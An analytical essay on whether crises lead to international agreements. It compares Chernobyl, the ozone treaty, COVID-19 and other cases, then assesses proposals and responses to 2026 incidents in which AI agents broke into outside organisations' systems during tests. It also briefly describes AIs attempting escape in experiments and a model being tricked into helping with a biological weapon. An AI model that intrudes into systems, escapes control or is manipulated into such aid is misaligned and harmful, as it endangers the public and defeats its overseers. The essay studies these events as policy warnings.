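In September 2026 world leaders held a special UN meeting on pandemics while the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record was spreading in Congo. They could not agree on even a non-binding declaration. The draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The United States objected to what it called "divisive ideologies" and to any mention of the annex, while the EU and Germany wanted a stronger text. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) reported that wars, disasters and AI had taken over the leaders' agenda. The General Assembly's president, Khalilur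 Rahman, said of COVID-19 that "sometimes it is easier to pretend that it never happened".

On 12 October the General Assembly adopted the pandemic declaration by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States voting against, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The vote shows that most governments still support preparedness in principle, but their willingness to pay for it every year has faded.

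### When shocks have led to agreements

Other shocks have produced binding agreements within months. The table compares seven shocks that bear on AI. Chatham House examined three of them (the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19), which it chose because they differed in scale and in how governments responded. The other four are well-documented nuclear and environmental cases, three of which people in AI policy often cite. The table includes Fukushima because it has the same severity rating as Chernobyl on the official scale. The entries are rough judgements.

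| Shock | Serious harm across borders? | Cause agreed? | Capable international body? | Proposal ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | No | American reforms, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Feared | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty in two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Stricter rules for banks |
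| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Yes | Yes | Partly | Non-binding action plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | A software fix | British reforms, little abroad |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Weak | Partly | Amended rules, unfinished treaty |

People who hope for a useful warning usually have Chernobyl in mind. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the country affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made this possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, and both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985, which negotiators could turn into treaties.

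The conventions were also modest. They require a government to warn its neighbours after an accident but don't regulate how it runs its reactors. Governments didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. A shock can quickly produce the parts of an agreement that demand little of governments, but the more demanding parts take much longer.

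Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, eleven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In the meantime, the UN Environment Programme brought governments together and drafted a framework treaty, and the chemical company DuPont worked on substitutes for CFCs. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, pushed for a strong agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with partial cuts that governments could tighten later, and they did. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

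Three Mile Island did much less harm than Chernobyl and led to no treaty. A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but little radiation escaped, so other governments treated it as an American problem. Within nine months, American power companies had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their records. Most operators elsewhere did not want a similar institute until Chernobyl, seven years after Three Mile Island, and they then copied the American one.

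Chatham House draws a similar lesson from the financial crisis. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, they broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and every large economy was suffering. This allowed them to set up the Financial Stability Board and agree on Basel III, rules that require banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in those rules but had to live with them.

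WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed elsewhere because no international body had the authority to reorganise the response for every country.

COVID-19 did far more damage than any of the other shocks, which shows that even a very large shock is not sufficient. Chatham House points out that governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another, and competed for vaccines. The WHO had no power to enforce anything.

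Agreements seem more likely when harm crosses borders, people agree on its cause, a trusted body can call a meeting, and someone has already written a proposal. But the evidence for any single condition is weak, because seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions that tend to occur together. The cases also aren't a random sample. Researchers remember the disasters that changed something, so the sample probably makes success look too common. In the ozone case, governments signed the protocol before scientists had confirmed what caused the hole, so agreement on the cause may not always be necessary.

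Researchers often add a fifth condition, that politics must be favourable. This is surely true but hard to use in advance, because people usually treat the agreement itself as evidence that the politics were favourable.

### Writing the agreement before the crisis

Chatham House argues that governments can prepare for an AI crisis even if they can't agree to prevent one. Attention after a crisis lasts only until another issue replaces it or the people with something to lose regroup. Negotiators who don't already have a draft are likely to miss that period, so Chatham House wants officials to draft treaties now and keep them ready.

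It gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators but turned out to warm the planet. An American-led group had fully drafted a plan to cut their use in stages years before the plan had enough support. When governments were ready in 2016, they could add it to the Montreal Protocol relatively quickly.

An AI treaty of this kind would have a fixed core, including its purpose, its main obligations and the uses of AI that no country may permit. Governments could add whichever parts suited the crisis, since a failure in financial markets would need different measures from an escaped model. Existing bodies would enforce the treaty where possible. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its plans for banking crises to cover crises that AI causes.

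Chatham House also wants governments to give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, with triggers set in advance. Most institutes now study risks and give advice. They would also need technical tools, such as procedures for shutting down a model, and direct contacts in rival countries, like the Cold War telephone links.

The one serious weakness in Chatham House's plan is that it would let governments draft the framework now but leave difficult questions, including enforcement and who pays, until they approve it. Pandemic negotiators did much the same when they adopted their agreement and left the annex for later, and the annex then held up everything else. A draft that omits the main dispute may save only a few weeks in a crisis, because governments will still have to settle that dispute while attention lasts. Officials would do better to use the quiet period to work on the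 hardest clause, even if they don't finish it.

### Whether COVID-19 shows that warnings fail

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, thinks even good preparation may not be enough. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He argued that if they couldn't get governments to behave sensibly about dangerous viruses just after a pandemic, they shouldn't expect to succeed with AI.

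The main test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Soares thought it should be an easy target because few researchers do it, governments pay for much of it, and critics see little benefit. Nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19, so governments had a new reason to be careful. Yet by 2022, in Soares's judgement, campaigners had achieved almost nothing. AI would be much harder because a large industry profits from it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is less concrete.

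*Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two further reasons for doubt. First, the warnings may arrive gradually. People dismiss an AI's attempt to escape in a contrived experiment, and when a later AI tries a little harder, they treat it as old news. Second, the first clear disaster will probably involve an AI too weak to take over, so people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon, the model's developer can argue that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

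According to the page, a small disaster could still lead to a strong response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. This is an unflattering example of Chatham House's argument that people with a plan decide what a crisis leads to.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the best counterargument was that a government can be good at one thing and bad at an easier one. Governments are large and inconsistent, so their failure on viruses is only one example and doesn't settle what they would do about AI. But Kokotajlo suggested this left perhaps a 10% chance of a sane response.

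How much one case should change someone's mind depends on how good a test it was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will respond well to a warning about AI. If governments that would respond well had an 80% chance of restricting the virus research, and governments that wouldn't had a 10% chance, then seeing no restriction should lower the estimate from 50% to about 18%. If the 80% were only 50%, the estimate would fall to about 36%. Soares and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether 80% or 50% is closer to the truth.

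The view that governments respond badly to a shock seems more reasonable than the view that they don't respond at all. In May 2025, five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. That response was slow and covered only public money in one country. Virus research is also a worse test of how governments respond than it looks, because the argument over where COVID-19 came from made the subject partisan. Governments have restrained things that were harder to give up. Many countries had strong reasons to want nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread.

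Others replied to Soares that a warning could persuade AI companies to slow down, or researchers to work on safety, without a new law or other government action.

### Responses to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI called the best-known case, in July, a "warning shot".

The conditions above gave no reason to expect a treaty. The incidents did little visible harm to other countries, AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and governments had no agreed text ready. The closest precedent is Three Mile Island, which caused more fear than harm and led to reform within one country and one industry. The responses up to early December look similar.

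| Response | Date | Would it bind companies? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 29 September | No | First deadlines approaching |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | September | Yes | Not passed |
| Non-profits' lawsuit against AI companies | 12 November | If they win | Before the court |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | If the state wins | Before the court |
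| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | No | In progress |

The accord is the broadest response. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. It had no firm public timetable until December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

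Outside auditors could matter a great deal if they can see the most capable models before release and publish what they find, but they could also become a formality. After Three Mile Island, American power companies hired inspectors who worked alongside a government regulator that could shut down a reactor. Under a voluntary accord, nobody has that power over an AI model, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can ignore them and face only some embarrassment.

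The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, argues that these include products already in use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is easier to defend because it targets a dangerous activity and doesn't affect existing products.

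The lawsuits rely on existing laws, so they could produce binding orders without a vote in Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public through inadequate safeguards and argues that the company should have foreseen the July break-in. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profits had asked a court to stop several companies from developing more advanced models. The state's case looks more promising because it concerns a particular event with identifiable victims, but a court may take years to decide it.

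Anthropic's delay is the only measure in the table that has changed a company's plans for building a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, so the delay may not be a response to the summer's shocks.

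The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's delay of its next large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The estimate comes from a model and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but a small effect is plausible because the delay affects only one company, whose smaller research projects continue. The delay is still useful if Anthropic uses the time to improve security, which would protect the model for as long as it exists.

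None of these five measures yet imposes a binding limit on how a company develops AI. In the same length of time after Chernobyl, governments had adopted two treaties. But Chernobyl gave them more reason to act, since it spread fallout across Europe, while the AI break-ins killed nobody. Soares's prediction has been fairly accurate about governments but looks too pessimistic about companies, which have at least accepted outside auditors and, in one case, a delay. It is impossible to say how much of this response the incidents caused, because AI insiders also issued public warnings in September, between the break-ins and the accord.

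The one advantage of voluntary measures is speed. A company can hire an auditor in weeks, and the danger may arrive before a law does. But a pledge lasts only while the people who made it want to keep it. Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes, and a future president can drop the accord. The pandemic record suggests that any such retreat would probably be quiet. Governments missed a deadline, renewed a fund with less money, and let the monitors' mandates expire, but none announced that it had stopped caring about pandemics.

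### How to tell whether attention is fading

The first evidence will come at the end of December, when the six companies are due to have their auditors in place. If a company missed the date by a few weeks, that would mean little by itself, but it would be more worrying if neither the White House nor the press asked why. The standards due at the end of January are a better test, because companies will find it easier to hire an auditor than to accept rules about what the auditor may see.

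Another test will come when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed will lapse, so supporters of a ban will have to reintroduce theirs. A new bill with more sponsors, or sponsors from both parties, would suggest that support is growing. If the only supporters are the ones who spoke up in 2026, the incidents probably changed few minds in Congress.

Budgets are better evidence of commitment than speeches. In pandemic policy, 153 countries were still voting for preparedness after many donors had begun cutting its funding. The equivalent in AI would be a government that praised its safety institute while freezing its staffing, or companies that kept their safety teams but stopped giving them computing power. Another sign to watch is whether companies still give outside investigators access. OpenAI let METR investigate after the July break-in. If companies refuse such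 access after the next incident, the public will know less about it and see less reason to worry.

Headlines and polls are a weaker guide. Downs expected public interest to fall anyway, and the treaties that followed Chernobyl still apply though few people think about them. A drop in interest matters most before governments have made anything binding, as is the case with AI at the end of 2026.
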